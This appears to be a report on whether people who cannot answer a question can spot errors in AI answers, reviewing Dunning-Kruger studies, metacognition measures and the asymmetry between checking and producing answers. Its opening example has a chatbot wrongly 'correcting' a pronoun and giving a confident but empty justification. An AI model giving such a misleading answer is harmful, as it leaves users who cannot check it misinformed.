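# The double curse of incompetence when novices evaluate AI answers

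## The argument and the terms it needs

The double curse of incompetence is the argument that a person who lacks the knowledge to answer a question also lacks the knowledge to see that an answer is wrong. The phrase goes back to a 2003 psychology paper, *Why People Fail to Recognize Their Own Incompetence*, which described poor performers as "doubly cursed". That paper was about how people judge their own work. When the argument is applied to artificial intelligence, the worry is that people tend to ask a question because they do not know the answer, so they are badly placed to notice a mistake.

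A woman writes "Please send the tickets to my brother and me" but is unsure of the last word, so she asks a chatbot, a program that answers typed requests in ordinary language, to correct the sentence. It returns "Please send the tickets to my brother and I", with a note that "I" is the form for careful writing. This is wrong, because English uses the object form "me" after a preposition such as "to", even when the pronoun is joined to a noun like "my brother". Someone who knew this rule could reject the correction immediately, but would not have needed to ask. The woman thinks "my brother and I" sounds educated, and she has only the sound to judge by.

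A current chatbot would almost certainly have left her sentence alone, and she would have accepted that just as readily, with no better reason. The curse is that she cannot tell right corrections from wrong ones. In this report, a novice is anyone who lacks the knowledge to answer the question at hand unaided, so she is a novice here even if she is an expert in another subject, such as chemistry.

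### Three claims

People who invoke the double curse in discussions of AI may mean any of three things:

1. The shared-knowledge claim: answering a question and judging an answer to it draw on the same knowledge.
2. The detection claim: a novice therefore cannot tell a good AI answer from a bad one.
3. The self-estimate claim: AI help raises people's scores while their view of their own performance stays too high, or becomes so.

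The shared-knowledge claim is the original one. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, also explained it with grammar, where the skills needed to build a grammatical sentence are the same ones needed to recognise one, and so to notice a mistake. They wrote that this is "often" true, and that it applies to judging competence in general, "one's own or anyone else's". Because the claim covers judging anyone's competence, it can be extended from exam papers to chatbot answers. To test it, researchers need the same people to produce and judge answers on the same material. A stronger test is to teach the relevant rule to half the group and see whether their judging improves along with their answering.

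The detection claim also assumes that a novice who lacks the rule has no other way to judge the answer, which does not follow. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, treats the general difficulty as the novice/expert problem, which is how a layperson can decide which expert to believe. He points out that a scientist evaluating a colleague starts from her own opinions about the subject, while a novice has no such opinions, or none she trusts. But a juror who never saw the crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and how good his eyesight is. The letter-writer can likewise open a grammar book, or learn how often this chatbot gets pronouns right. She can also drop the brother from the sentence and hear that "send the tickets to I" is wrong, since some answers are much easier to check than to produce.

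A test of detection has to show right and wrong AI answers to people whose knowledge the researchers have measured. It has to count both the wrong answers they accept and the right answers they reject, because someone who rejects every answer catches every error without showing any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The self-estimate claim concerns what a person thinks of her own performance, rather than what she thinks of an answer. An expert can overrate her AI-assisted score, and a novice can estimate hers accurately. The double curse also does not produce overconfidence by itself, because a person who cannot tell right from wrong may notice this and suspend judgement, that is, decline to answer because she does not know. Kruger and Dunning closed this gap by assuming that people usually pick the option that seems most reasonable to them, so those who fail to notice that they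 performed poorly will assume they performed well. This is plausible for someone who worked the answer out, but less obviously true of someone who just received it from an AI.

Evidence for the self-estimate claim therefore has to include actual and estimated scores, both from people with AI help and from comparable people without it. A study without the second group can show that AI users overrate themselves, but not that AI contributes to this.

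The claim that unskilled people misjudge their own work is easily confused with the claim that AI weakens its users' self-knowledge. A commentary from the Boston public radio station WBUR (2026) opens with a comedian who keeps repeating a bad punchline because he is sure it works, then moves within a paragraph to research on AI weakening users' self-knowledge. The comedian illustrates a lack of skill, but the research concerns an effect of a tool, which may also affect skilled users. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, makes a similar complaint about the popular idea that AI amplifies the Dunning-Kruger effect. That effect is the finding that low scorers overestimate their scores most, and the double curse is one explanation of it. Koch separates four things: the quality of a person's work, their understanding of it, the match between their confidence and their accuracy, and their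 opinion of their own ability. These tend to rise and fall together when people work without a tool, but a chatbot can improve the work without improving the person's understanding of it.

### What AI changes

In the classic setting, a student judges an answer she wrote in her own words and gets a mark the following week. Very little of this is true when the answer comes from a chatbot.

Someone who evaluates an AI answer is judging work they didn't produce. Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, describe this as a shift from generating content to evaluating it. People who write a sentence themselves may remember hesitating or guessing, which is rough evidence of how good the sentence is. They have no such evidence for a correction that arrives complete. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital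 Technology on Cognition* (2026), instant and fluent AI answers weaken the signals of difficulty that normally prompt people to check, especially in novices. This may be partly offset if rejecting a machine's sentence hurts their pride less than rejecting their own.

The letter-writer now also has to manage both her confidence in the chatbot ("it is usually right about grammar") and her confidence in herself ("I would notice if it were wrong"). Tankelevitch and colleagues rightly treat these as distinct, because the first may be well founded when the second is not.

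A novice's essay used to read like a novice's essay, as Koch observes, so style gave a reader some idea of the writer's knowledge. AI help breaks that link. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, similarly argues that a human expert's smooth rebuttal is evidence of familiarity with a debate and of rhetorical skill, both of which an industry's hired advocate may have in abundance. The chatbot's remark about "careful writing" likewise sounds like a reason but provides no evidence, and a reader has to know the rule about prepositions to see that.

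Finally, users often never find out whether they judged an answer correctly. The letter goes out, the tickets arrive, and nobody mentions the pronoun. To adjust their confidence, people need an objective measure, such as the number of errors they correctly spotted. Tankelevitch and colleagues note that such a measure is hard to define for much generated text, such as an email. Without this feedback, a user can grow more confident with each uneventful exchange, whether or not the answers were any good.

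### Measuring how well people judge themselves

Psychologists discuss all this as metacognition, which means judging and steering one's own thinking, including judging whether one knows enough to answer. The double curse concerns the part called self-monitoring, which is tracking how well one is doing during and after a task. The letter-writer is monitoring when she notices that she has no grounds for accepting the correction, and steering when she reaches for the grammar book as a result.

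There are several ways to measure self-monitoring, and the same person can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose Joan and Peter each correct ten sentences with a chatbot's help, and each gets six right. After each sentence, they state, as a percentage, how confident they are that the final version is correct. At the end, both estimate that they got eight right.

| | Confidence on the six right answers | Confidence on the four wrong answers | Estimated score | Actual score |
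|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 65, 65, 65, 65 | 8 | 6 |
| Peter | 90, 90, 90, 70, 70, 70 | 90, 90, 70, 70 | 8 | 6 |

Overestimation is the estimated score minus the actual score, when that is positive. It is two for both of them. (Some papers subtract the other way round. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a positive number means that people underrated themselves.)

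Yet only Joan knows which answers are wrong. Given ten minutes to look things up, she would go straight to the four wrong sentences, while Peter would start with the five he doubts and find two errors among them. Joan has greater sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever their overall level of confidence.

A common measure of sensitivity is the AUC, or "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Joan rated the right answer higher in all 24, so her AUC is 1, a perfect score. Peter rated the right answer higher in six pairs, lower in six and the same in twelve, so his AUC is 12 out of 24, or 0.5, the value for guessing. The curve plots the share of right answers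 rated above a cut-off between "confident" and "not confident" against the share of wrong answers rated above it, for every possible cut-off.

If both of them took 20 points off every rating, their ratings would add up to an expected score of exactly six. The overestimation would be gone, but neither AUC would change. Peter would estimate his total correctly and still have no idea which sentences to fix. Fleming and Lau (2014) explain more generally in *How to measure metacognition* that a single overall estimate cannot separate a person's habitual level of confidence from their ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, so researchers need a rating on each answer. Overestimation is therefore the right quantity for the self-estimate claim, while sensitivity is much closer to what the detection claim is about.

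Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. A well-calibrated person is right on about 70% of the answers she gives with 70% confidence. Joan and Peter are both overconfident overall, averaging 80% confidence but getting only 60% of answers right. Peter was right on three of the five answers he rated at 90% and three of the five he rated at 70%, so he was off by 30 points and by 10. Joan was right every time at 90% and wrong every time at 65%, so she was off by 10 points and by 65. The standard calibration score squares each of these gaps and averages them over the ten answers, and a lower score is better. Peter gets 0.05 and Joan gets 0.175, so he is better calibrated even though she is the one who can find the errors.

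A third user might know no grammar but have learned from this chatbot's track record that it gets six in ten such sentences right. If she put 60% on every answer, her calibration would be perfect, her overestimation would be zero, and her AUC would be 0.5. Knowing the chatbot's reliability would give her a reason to have someone else check an important letter, but she still couldn't identify which sentence was wrong.

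The AUC is undefined for anyone whose answers are all right or all wrong, because it needs pairs of right and wrong answers to compare. *Designing Against Deskilling* leaves such people out of its AUC analysis. If AI help pushes many people to full marks, this can exclude a good part of the sample. The AUC also depends on how hard the task is. Someone who guesses every answer cannot beat 0.5, since her right answers are luck, and Fleming and Lau note that the same person will appear more sensitive on an easy task than on a hard one. A gap in AUC between people with and without AI may therefore reflect their different scores rather than a change in self-monitoring. Fleming and Lau correct for this by expressing sensitivity relative to task performance, which they call metacognitive efficiency.

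Researchers in this field use terms inconsistently. Tankelevitch and colleagues call sensitivity "resolution", while Fleming and Lau list "metacognitive accuracy" as another name for it. But Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, use "metacognitive accuracy" for how closely people's estimates match their actual performance. They treat sensitivity and the Dunning-Kruger pattern as separate questions. A headline that AI lowers metacognitive accuracy could therefore mean that people estimate their overall performance less accurately, or that they have become worse at spotting their errors. The two can differ widely, as the example of Joan and Peter shows.

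### The kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied the three claims with very different designs. Self-assessment studies without AI provide evidence on the shared-knowledge claim, mostly by asking people to judge their own answers. Experiments in which people get help from AI compare their actual scores with their own estimates. This suits the self-estimate claim but reveals little about detection unless people also rate each answer. Other experiments test detection directly by planting wrong AI answers, at an error rate the experimenters choose. Comparisons of novices with experts on the same output can show whether subject knowledge makes the difference, and AI researchers have also run experiments on non-experts who must judge between answers they could not have produced. Observation and surveys capture what people do outside experiments, usually with no record of which answers were right.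 Trials of remedies can also help explain why people miss errors. If a prompt that teaches no grammar makes people better at catching bad corrections, then missing knowledge was not the only cause.

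## Self-assessment studies without AI, and the dispute over them

Kruger and Dunning set the pattern for research on self-assessment in 1999, with four studies in which people took a test and then guessed how well they had done. Psychologists still argue about these studies, mostly about one graph. They rarely discuss two of the experiments, which are much more relevant than the graph to how novices judge AI answers.

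### The four studies of 1999

The participants, all undergraduates at Cornell University, took a test and then estimated their percentile rank among their fellow students, where 50 is average and 90 means doing better than 90% of the others. Kruger and Dunning sorted them into quarters by score and compared each quarter's actual rank with its estimate.

On the humour test, students rated 30 jokes and scored higher the closer their ratings were to those of a panel of professional comedians. The logic questions came from a practice book for the law school admission test, and the grammar questions from a similar book for teachers. Each grammar question showed a sentence with an underlined part that the student could keep or replace. The last test consisted of ten card puzzles.

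| Test | Students | Lowest quarter's actual percentile | Percentile they gave their own ability | Right answers, estimated and actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 65 | 12 | 58 | not asked |
| Logic | 45 | 12 | 68 | 14.2 and 9.6 of 20 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 67 | 12.9 and 9.2 of 20 |
| Card puzzles | 140 | 13 | 55 | 5.5 and 0.3 of 10 |

Averaged over the four studies, the lowest quarter scored at the 12th percentile but believed they were at the 62nd. The top quarter underestimated their rank. In the grammar study they scored at the 89th percentile but put their test performance at the 70th, even though they estimated that they had 16.9 answers right, close to the actual 16.4. Kruger and Dunning concluded that high scorers judge their own performance well but overrate everyone else's, because they assume that what they find easy is easy for others too.

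The groups were small for such a famous result, with only eleven people in the lowest quarter of the logic study. The humour test also had a shaky standard, since one of the eight comedians disagreed with the rest so much that Kruger and Dunning dropped that comedian's ratings. In the logic study, students' estimates were barely related to their scores, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.19 (0 is no relation and 1 a perfect one). That fits a general inability to judge oneself at least as well as it fits a special inability of low scorers, a point critics later took up.

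### Low scorers as judges of other people

Four to six weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning brought back the 17 students who had scored in the bottom quarter and the 19 in the top quarter. Each student received five tests completed by other students and estimated how many answers were right on each. The estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.37 for the bottom quarter and 0.66 for the top quarter. Over all five tests, the bottom quarter's estimates were off by a total of 17.4 questions and the top quarter's by 9.2, or about 3.5 and 1.8 questions per test.

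This grading task is the part of the 1999 paper closest to a novice evaluating an AI answer, because the graders were assessing someone else's finished work and their pride was not at stake. As the shared-knowledge claim predicts, graders who knew less grammar were worse at judging how much others knew.

The lowest quarter's grades still tracked the real scores to some degree, with a correlation of 0.37. This may be because they compared each answer with the one they would have given. They had been right on about nine questions in 20 themselves, which is often enough to tell a strong test from a weak one. The task didn't fully measure error detection, because graders reported only a total for each test. Someone who passed a test's only two wrong answers and failed two right ones would have reported the correct total without finding an error. With 36 graders and only five tests each, the gap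 in correlations just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The graders then saw their own tests again and re-rated themselves. *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011), a review of the field by one of the two original researchers, reports that the high scorers, having seen how ordinary the other tests were, raised their estimated standing on the test from about the 70th percentile to the 80th. The low scorers had seen better tests than their own but did not lower their estimates, which went from about the 61st percentile to the 65th, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

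Studies outside grammar offer some support. Dunning describes one in which medical trainees watched videotapes of others interviewing patients. The best interviewers then moved their self-ratings closer to their supervisors' view of them, while the worst did not change theirs. *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) cites a 2003 study by Carney and Harrigan in which people who were good at reading others also judged more accurately how well other people do this.

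### A ten-minute lesson in logic

The card puzzles allowed a stronger test, because Kruger and Dunning could teach the missing knowledge. A typical puzzle shows four cards marked A, 7, B and 4, and gives the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other. The task is to choose the cards that must be turned over to test the rule. Many people choose the A alone, or the A and the 7. The right answer is the A and the 4, because a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule, but the 7 is consistent with the rule whatever is on its other side.

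After all 140 students had taken the test, a random half spent about ten minutes on a training packet that explained how to solve problems like those on the test. The other half did an unrelated task. Then everyone went through their own answers and marked each as right or wrong. On average, the trained students judged 9.3 of their ten answers correctly, and the untrained students 6.3. In the lowest-scoring quarter, the averages were 9.3 and 3.5.

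Low scorers who received the lesson also lowered their estimate of how many puzzles they had solved, from 5.3 before it to 1.0 afterwards. Low scorers who had no lesson raised their estimate from 5.8 to 6.3 on a second look.

This is the best evidence for the shared-knowledge claim in the self-assessment literature, because the researchers changed what people knew and their judgments changed with it. Still, the lowest quarter's score of 9.3 is less impressive than it looks, because these students had solved only 0.3 puzzles on average and would have scored 9.7 by marking every answer as wrong. The lesson may have taught them to tell right answers from wrong ones, or it may have convinced them that they had got everything wrong, and the measure cannot separate better sensitivity from lower confidence. The comparison across all the students is more informative because they averaged about five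 right answers in ten, although many of them had solved either all the puzzles or almost none.

The puzzles are also an unusually favourable case, because one rule solves all ten, so teaching it effectively gives people the answers. Few questions that people bring to an adviser can be solved by learning a single rule.

Dunning reports a later analysis of the same data that helps explain the misplaced confidence. Students who applied a rule consistently felt that they knew the subject, whether or not the rule was correct. Among those who treated all ten puzzles the same way, 28 had every answer right and estimated that they had 8.9 right on average, while eight had every answer wrong and estimated 8.3.

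### How far the curse is meant to reach

The 2003 paper that gave the double curse its name stated the idea more strongly than the original paper had. It said that in many domains the skills needed to answer correctly are virtually identical to those needed to judge answers, and concluded that people without them cannot tell whether anybody's answers are right or recognise a better answer. "Cannot" is too strong for the grading experiment, where low scorers were worse judges but their grades still bore some relation to the truth.

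Kruger and Dunning had made a more careful claim in 1999, excluding areas where judging a performance takes different skills from producing it. An art appraiser can evaluate fine calligraphy without a hand steady enough to produce it, and a basketball coach may understand the game but be unable to dunk. In such areas, people who are bad at something can still see that they are bad at it.

They also thought that people need some minimum of knowledge before they can overrate themselves. Most people know, for example, that they cannot translate Slovenian proverbs. In his 2011 review, Dunning develops this into a threshold, arguing that people claim expertise they lack only when they have enough fragments of information to put together a plausible response. Few people would volunteer to perform heart surgery on a friend, but many football fans think they could manage the team. Dunning calls the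 fragments "reach-around" knowledge, meaning general ideas that seem relevant to a question but don't really help answer it.

Survey respondents sometimes give opinions on laws they know nothing about, and they do so more often when "don't know" isn't offered as an answer. When researchers asked about an invented "monetary control act", 14% of respondents gave an opinion even though they could choose "don't know". About 36% did when the researchers removed that option.

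The threshold limits overconfidence but doesn't help people detect errors. A tourist who knows she doesn't speak Slovenian, for example, still cannot judge a translation from it. The calligraphy example is a more serious problem for the double curse, because the judge can tell good work from bad without being able to produce it.

Dunning's review also contains evidence that the curse depends more on particular pieces of knowledge than on the person. In a 2009 study, first-year nursing students dressed a wound and then watched themselves on video with an instructor, looking for moments when they might have contaminated it. Of the possible contaminations the instructor identified, the students noticed 92% of those involving gloves, but only 15% of those involving swabs and 24% of those involving cleaning solution. The same student could judge one part of the task well and another poorly, so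 catching one kind of error doesn't mean she will catch the next.

Omissions are especially hard to see. Dunning and Caputo asked people to find as many English words as possible in a grid of letters. On average, players thought they had missed 18 words but had actually missed 154, and their guesses were unrelated to the number they had missed. After seeing the full list, players lowered their opinion of their own skill.

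### The same graph without a curse

The dispute over the 1999 studies has mostly concerned the graph that compares actual with estimated standing for each quarter of the class. Actual standing rises steeply from the lowest quarter to the highest, while the estimates are almost flat and somewhat above the middle. The double curse would explain this pattern, but so would much more mundane causes.

In a class where no student has any idea how they did, everyone might guess the 66th percentile, which is close to the average guess in the 1999 studies. The lowest quarter, who average about the 12th percentile, would then overestimate themselves by about 54 points, while the top quarter, who average about the 88th, would underestimate themselves by about 22. This would reproduce the famous graph, including the larger error among the weakest students, even though the best and worst students are equally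 ignorant of where they stand.

Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, argued against Kruger and Dunning that two effects explain why low scorers misjudge their performance more than high scorers do (Krueger and Kruger are different people). The first is regression to the mean, in which people who are extreme on one of two loosely related measures are, on average, less extreme on the other. The second is the common belief that one is better than average, which raises all the estimates and so increases low scorers' error and reduces high scorers' error. Krueger and Mueller repeated the experiment, and the difference in error disappeared when they statistically removed either effect. They also tested several variables that might have linked low scores to inflated estimates, as a lack of metacognitive skill should, but none did.

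Kruger and Dunning anticipated the regression problem in 1999. They argued that regression alone would make the lowest and highest quarters wrong by similar amounts, and they were not. The imaginary class shows that this argument fails, because a shared belief in being above average is enough to make the errors unequal.

Luck makes the problem worse because, as the British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* explains, researchers use the same test score both to rank people and to work out how far off their estimates are. If a decent student has a bad day and scores in the lowest quarter, her sensible estimate of her usual standard counts as an overestimate.

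Some writers have dismissed the effect entirely. A popular 2022 post on the blog Economics from the Top Down, for example, says it "has nothing to do with human psychology". This goes too far, because if nobody in a class knew where they stood, that would be a striking fact about their psychology, even though it would not single out the weakest students. Dunning argues similarly in the 2011 review that calling the pattern regression merely relabels it unless one also explains why people's estimates are so loosely tied to their performance. That is fair, but it defends a much weaker claim than the double curse, since poor self-knowledge in everybody is not evidence that ignorance causes it.

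A useful test needs a pattern that would not appear if everyone were equally bad at judging themselves. If low scorers are worse at it, their estimates should follow their scores less closely than other people's do. On a graph with one point for each score, the line of estimates would then be flatter at the bottom and steeper towards the top. A graph with only four points, one for each quarter of the participants, is too coarse to show this bend reliably.

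In 2020 Gignac and Zajenkowski published a paper on valid ways to test the Dunning-Kruger hypothesis. Its title, as quoted in *Can the "Dunning-Kruger effect" be explained as a misunderstanding of regression* (2021), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, states that the effect "is (mostly) a statistical artefact", which leaves room for a small real effect. According to the post, critics had by then been making the point in leading journals for nearly twenty years with little result. Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, also counts Gignac and Zajenkowski among those who regard the pattern as a statistical necessity.

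A group's average can also be a poor description of its individual members. A critic writing in Social Science Space reports that nearly 80% of the unskilled students in one set of data were fairly good at estimating their real ability, and that 3.9% significantly underestimated it. That leaves about one in six who significantly overestimated it. These shares depend on how much error one allows in counting an estimate as "fairly good".

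### Hard tests and easy tests

Burson, Larrick and Klayman raised a different objection in 2006, which Ehrlinger and colleagues summarise. Few people know how well others have done, so nearly everyone thinks they did better than most after an easy test and worse than most after a hard one. Low scorers therefore greatly overestimate their standing on an easy test. On a hard test they judge it correctly, while high scorers greatly underestimate theirs. Burson and colleagues found this with trivia questions and word puzzles, and concluded that the 1999 results depended on tests that felt easy.

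Ehrlinger and colleagues reply that the 1999 tests were not easy. Students averaged 66% on the grammar test and 49% on the card puzzles, and the lowest quarter solved 3% of the puzzles but still thought they were slightly above average. Dunning adds that trivia is a poor choice of material because people can tell when they have no idea which year a treaty was signed. In his view, they know too little about such questions to come up with wrong answers that seem plausible.

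The main reply is that low scorers also overestimate their number of right answers, which involves no comparison with anyone. This answers an objection about percentiles well, but it does not establish the curse. Moore and Healy, who distinguish overestimating one's score from overrating one's rank, find that on difficult tasks people generally overestimate their scores but rank themselves too low. A test is by definition difficult for the people who fail it. Kruger and Dunning came close to saying this when they wrote that the result is much the same whether the task is hard or the person is unskilled. So low scorers could be overestimating their scores for the same reason anyone does on hard questions.

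### The reply of 2008

Ehrlinger and colleagues, including Kruger and Dunning, tried to address several of these objections at once, starting with real tasks. Among 124 students leaving a psychology exam, the lowest-scoring quarter thought they had scored 30 points out of 40 but had actually scored 22. At a college debating tournament where nobody learned the results until the preliminary rounds were over, the lowest quarter thought they had won 59% of their matches but had actually won 22%.

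To remove the effect of luck, they used the students' scores on a second exam five weeks later. The two sets of percentile ranks correlated at only 0.52, so a single exam was a noisy measure of how good a student was. Correcting for the noise made the line of estimates about twice as steep, but it was still shallow. The lowest quarter still overestimated their standing by about 44 percentile points, down from 49.

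This rules out the idea that the pattern in the graph comes mainly from good and bad days, but it doesn't address the other half of Krueger and Mueller's explanation. In the imaginary class where everybody guesses 66, correcting the exam scores would change nothing, because the error is in the guesses.

Two experiments by Ehrlinger and colleagues make it hard to believe that face-saving accounts for much of low scorers' overconfidence. In one, the researchers showed students $100 and offered it to anyone who could say exactly how many of 20 logic questions they had got right. Nobody won, and the offer did not make students more accurate. In the other, telling students that a professor would interview them about their answers did not help either, and if anything made low scorers more confident about their rank. With only 57 and 42 students, the experiments could easily have missed a modest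 effect.

Finally, Ehrlinger and colleagues estimated how students would have ranked themselves if they had known either their own score or the average score. Using four data sets, they calculated how much weight people gave to their guesses of each when judging their standing, then replaced one guess at a time with the true value. The lowest quarter had placed their performance at the 58th percentile. Knowing their own score would have lowered that estimate to the 28th, much closer to the true figure of 13, while knowing the average score would have raised it to the 63rd.

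Low scorers misjudge their standing because they misjudge their own work, and among the rival explanations only the double curse emphasises this. But the calculation starts from their inflated estimates of their scores and does not explain why they are inflated. A person might overestimate her score because she cannot recognise her mistakes, or because she began with a high opinion of herself and a hard test gave her little reason to revise it.

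### A model that can tell the explanations apart

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, a paper of 2021, turned these two possibilities into mathematics. The central idea is simple. Let p be a person's chance of answering a question right, and e the chance that she misjudges her answer, taking a right one for wrong or a wrong one for right. She will believe she was right when she was right and recognised it, or when she was wrong and failed to notice. The share of answers she believes right is therefore

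(1 − e)p + e(1 − p).

Suppose first that a novice and an expert are equally good at judging their answers, and then that the novice is worse at it.

| | Share right (p) | Chance of misjudging (e) | Share believed right | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, equal judgement | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Expert, equal judgement | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Novice, worse judgement | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.46 | +0.16 |
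| Expert, better judgement | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.82 | −0.08 |

In the first two rows, the novice overestimates and the expert underestimates, although neither is better at spotting errors. This happens because the novice has many wrong answers to mistake for right ones, and the expert has hardly any. The pattern appears without the curse, but adding it, as in the last two rows, makes the novice's error larger and the expert's smaller.

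In the full model, people also start a test with a prior belief about their ability, which they revise based on how the questions seemed to go. Even someone who judged every answer perfectly would therefore estimate a score between her actual result and her prior belief. This resembles regression to the mean, but it comes from the person's reasoning and would occur even if luck didn't affect the test. A confident prior belief raises everyone's estimates, much as the better-than-average belief does.

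Because many explanations produce the same general pattern, comparing novices with experts can't show which one is right. The explanations differ in how estimates change across the scores in between. Estimates rise with scores in a roughly straight line if e is the same for everybody, but the line bends upwards if e falls as scores rise. Detecting the bend requires many people at every score, including the rare very low and very high ones.

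Jansen and colleagues therefore recruited about 4,000 people online for each of two studies, one on grammar and one on logic, and reconstructed the original questions as closely as they could. They excluded people who failed a check on the instructions, so that low scores would not simply reflect inattention. After this and a few other exclusions, 3,515 people remained in the grammar study and 3,543 in the logic study. On average, participants answered 10.2 of 20 grammar questions correctly and estimated 12.5. In the logic study, they answered 9.5 correctly and estimated 10.9. Fernandes and colleagues later reused the logic questions with people who had ChatGPT's help.

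In both studies the version with the curse fitted better, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance, and a curved line fitted better than a straight one. But letting e vary with the score reduced the model's squared error by only about 1% for grammar and 1.6% for logic. In the best-fitting version for grammar, e fell from 0.45 for someone with no right answers to 0.35 for someone with full marks. For logic it fell from 0.50, which is no better than tossing a coin, to 0.35. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that even people with perfect scores would misjudge about a third of their answers.

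They probably should not be taken so literally. Jansen and colleagues fitted the model to one overall estimate per person and had no ratings of individual answers, so they inferred e from the shape of a line. They acknowledge that it stands for a general readiness to learn from one's performance, and that other settings of the model would have a similar effect. The bend in the line also depends heavily on the few people with extreme scores. Someone who gets two out of 20 questions right, with five options each, has done worse than guessing would on average. Some of her overestimate may come from bad luck that she had no way of noticing.

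Even so, this is the best evidence on the statistical dispute, and it partly supports both sides. Most of the pattern in the famous graph can be explained without assuming that low scorers are especially bad at judging their own performance, although they do seem to be modestly worse at it.

### Which objections reach the premise

Regression, the better-than-average belief and task difficulty are serious objections to using the graph as evidence for the self-estimate claim, and anyone who finds the same graph among AI users will have to answer them too. They do not apply to the grading experiment, because they concern how people estimate their own scores, whereas the students in that experiment judged other people's work and were measured on how close they came to the true scores. They also cannot explain the effect of the logic lesson, because Kruger and Dunning assigned it at random after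 the test, and regression would have affected the trained and untrained students equally.

Krueger and Mueller's other result bears more directly on the premise. If no measure of metacognitive skill accounts for the link between low scores and inflated estimates, the curse may not cause the inflation. One version of Jansen and colleagues' model assumes that everyone misjudges answers equally often, which contradicts the premise, at least for judging one's own work. That version fit the data slightly but clearly less well than the alternative.

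Kruger and Dunning themselves raised the most far-reaching objection, that people can sometimes judge what they cannot make, as a calligraphy appraiser does. Their own experiments gave low scorers no chance to do this. The graders saw multiple-choice answers without any reasoning and had no grammar book to consult, so people who knew less grammar could be expected to judge it less well. The experiments support the claim that producing and judging answers take the same knowledge, but only for people who have nothing else to rely on. They leave open how much a novice could find out by other means.

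## Theory: when checking takes less knowledge than answering

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people's first thought is 10 cents. Suppose a chatbot gives that answer to a man who cannot solve the puzzle himself. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and together they cost $1.20, which is too much. He can reject the answer without knowing the right one. If the chatbot then offers 5 cents, he can confirm it, because 5 cents and $1.05 make $1.10.

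To work out the answer, he would have to write the equation x + (x + 1) = 1.10 or find the number by trial and error. To check a given answer, he only has to read the question carefully and add. So the claim that answering and checking take the same knowledge is false for this puzzle. He may still not bother to add, and researchers have used reasoning puzzles and faulty AI answers to test whether people do.

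### Puzzles that almost anyone can check

The number 8,633 is the product of two primes. Someone looking for them by trying 2, 3, 5 and so on would fail 23 times before reaching 89. Someone who already has the answer, 89 × 97, can check it with a single multiplication. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) explains that with very large primes, the multiplication still takes a split second but the search is practically impossible, and that internet security has relied on this difference. The same post points out that a student who cannot solve a differential equation can still check a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation. She needs to know how to differentiate, but not the techniques for finding solutions.

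Wei (2025) gives more examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but to check a finished grid you only have to confirm that every row, column and box contains each digit once and that the printed clues are unchanged. A team of engineers may need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works.

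Preparation can also make an answer easier to check. Reading someone else's code for mistakes is tedious, but with a good set of tests a programmer can run the code and see whether it gives the expected results. An answer key does the same for a maths competition. In both cases, someone with the relevant knowledge worked out the correct results in advance, so a novice can check answers without that knowledge. She still depends on that person's thoroughness, since a program can pass every test and fail on a case that nobody included.

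Computer scientists ask whether P, the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, is the same as NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Most researchers think the two classes differ, but according to Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, nobody had proved it by late November 2026. That month Anthropic and then OpenAI proved an algebraic counterpart, which Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a "warmup" to the main problem. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not show that checking is easy in general, because NP by definition contains only problems with quick checks. It would leave open how many of the questions people actually ask have quick checks.

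This work also measures effort, while the double curse concerns knowledge. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, yet anyone who can add can do it. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) lists two tasks that take about as much effort to check as to do: translating a paragraph, and pulling one number out of a table in each of a million documents. Anyone can check the numbers by opening the documents and reading the tables, though doing so is tedious, but a person who doesn't know the language cannot check the translation. Checking can also take little effort but a lot of knowledge, as when a lawyer sees in ten seconds a problem that her client could not find in a week.

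### A proof of 17 million lines

Checking an answer can take less knowledge than producing it, as with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. Reading it at one line a second, without stopping, would take more than six months.

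Establishing that the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct took about a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several checking programs accepted the proof, including some that outsiders had written independently in different programming languages. Two further programs confirmed that the final theorem is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as it appears in Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one of the independent checkers checked the whole proof in under half an hour.

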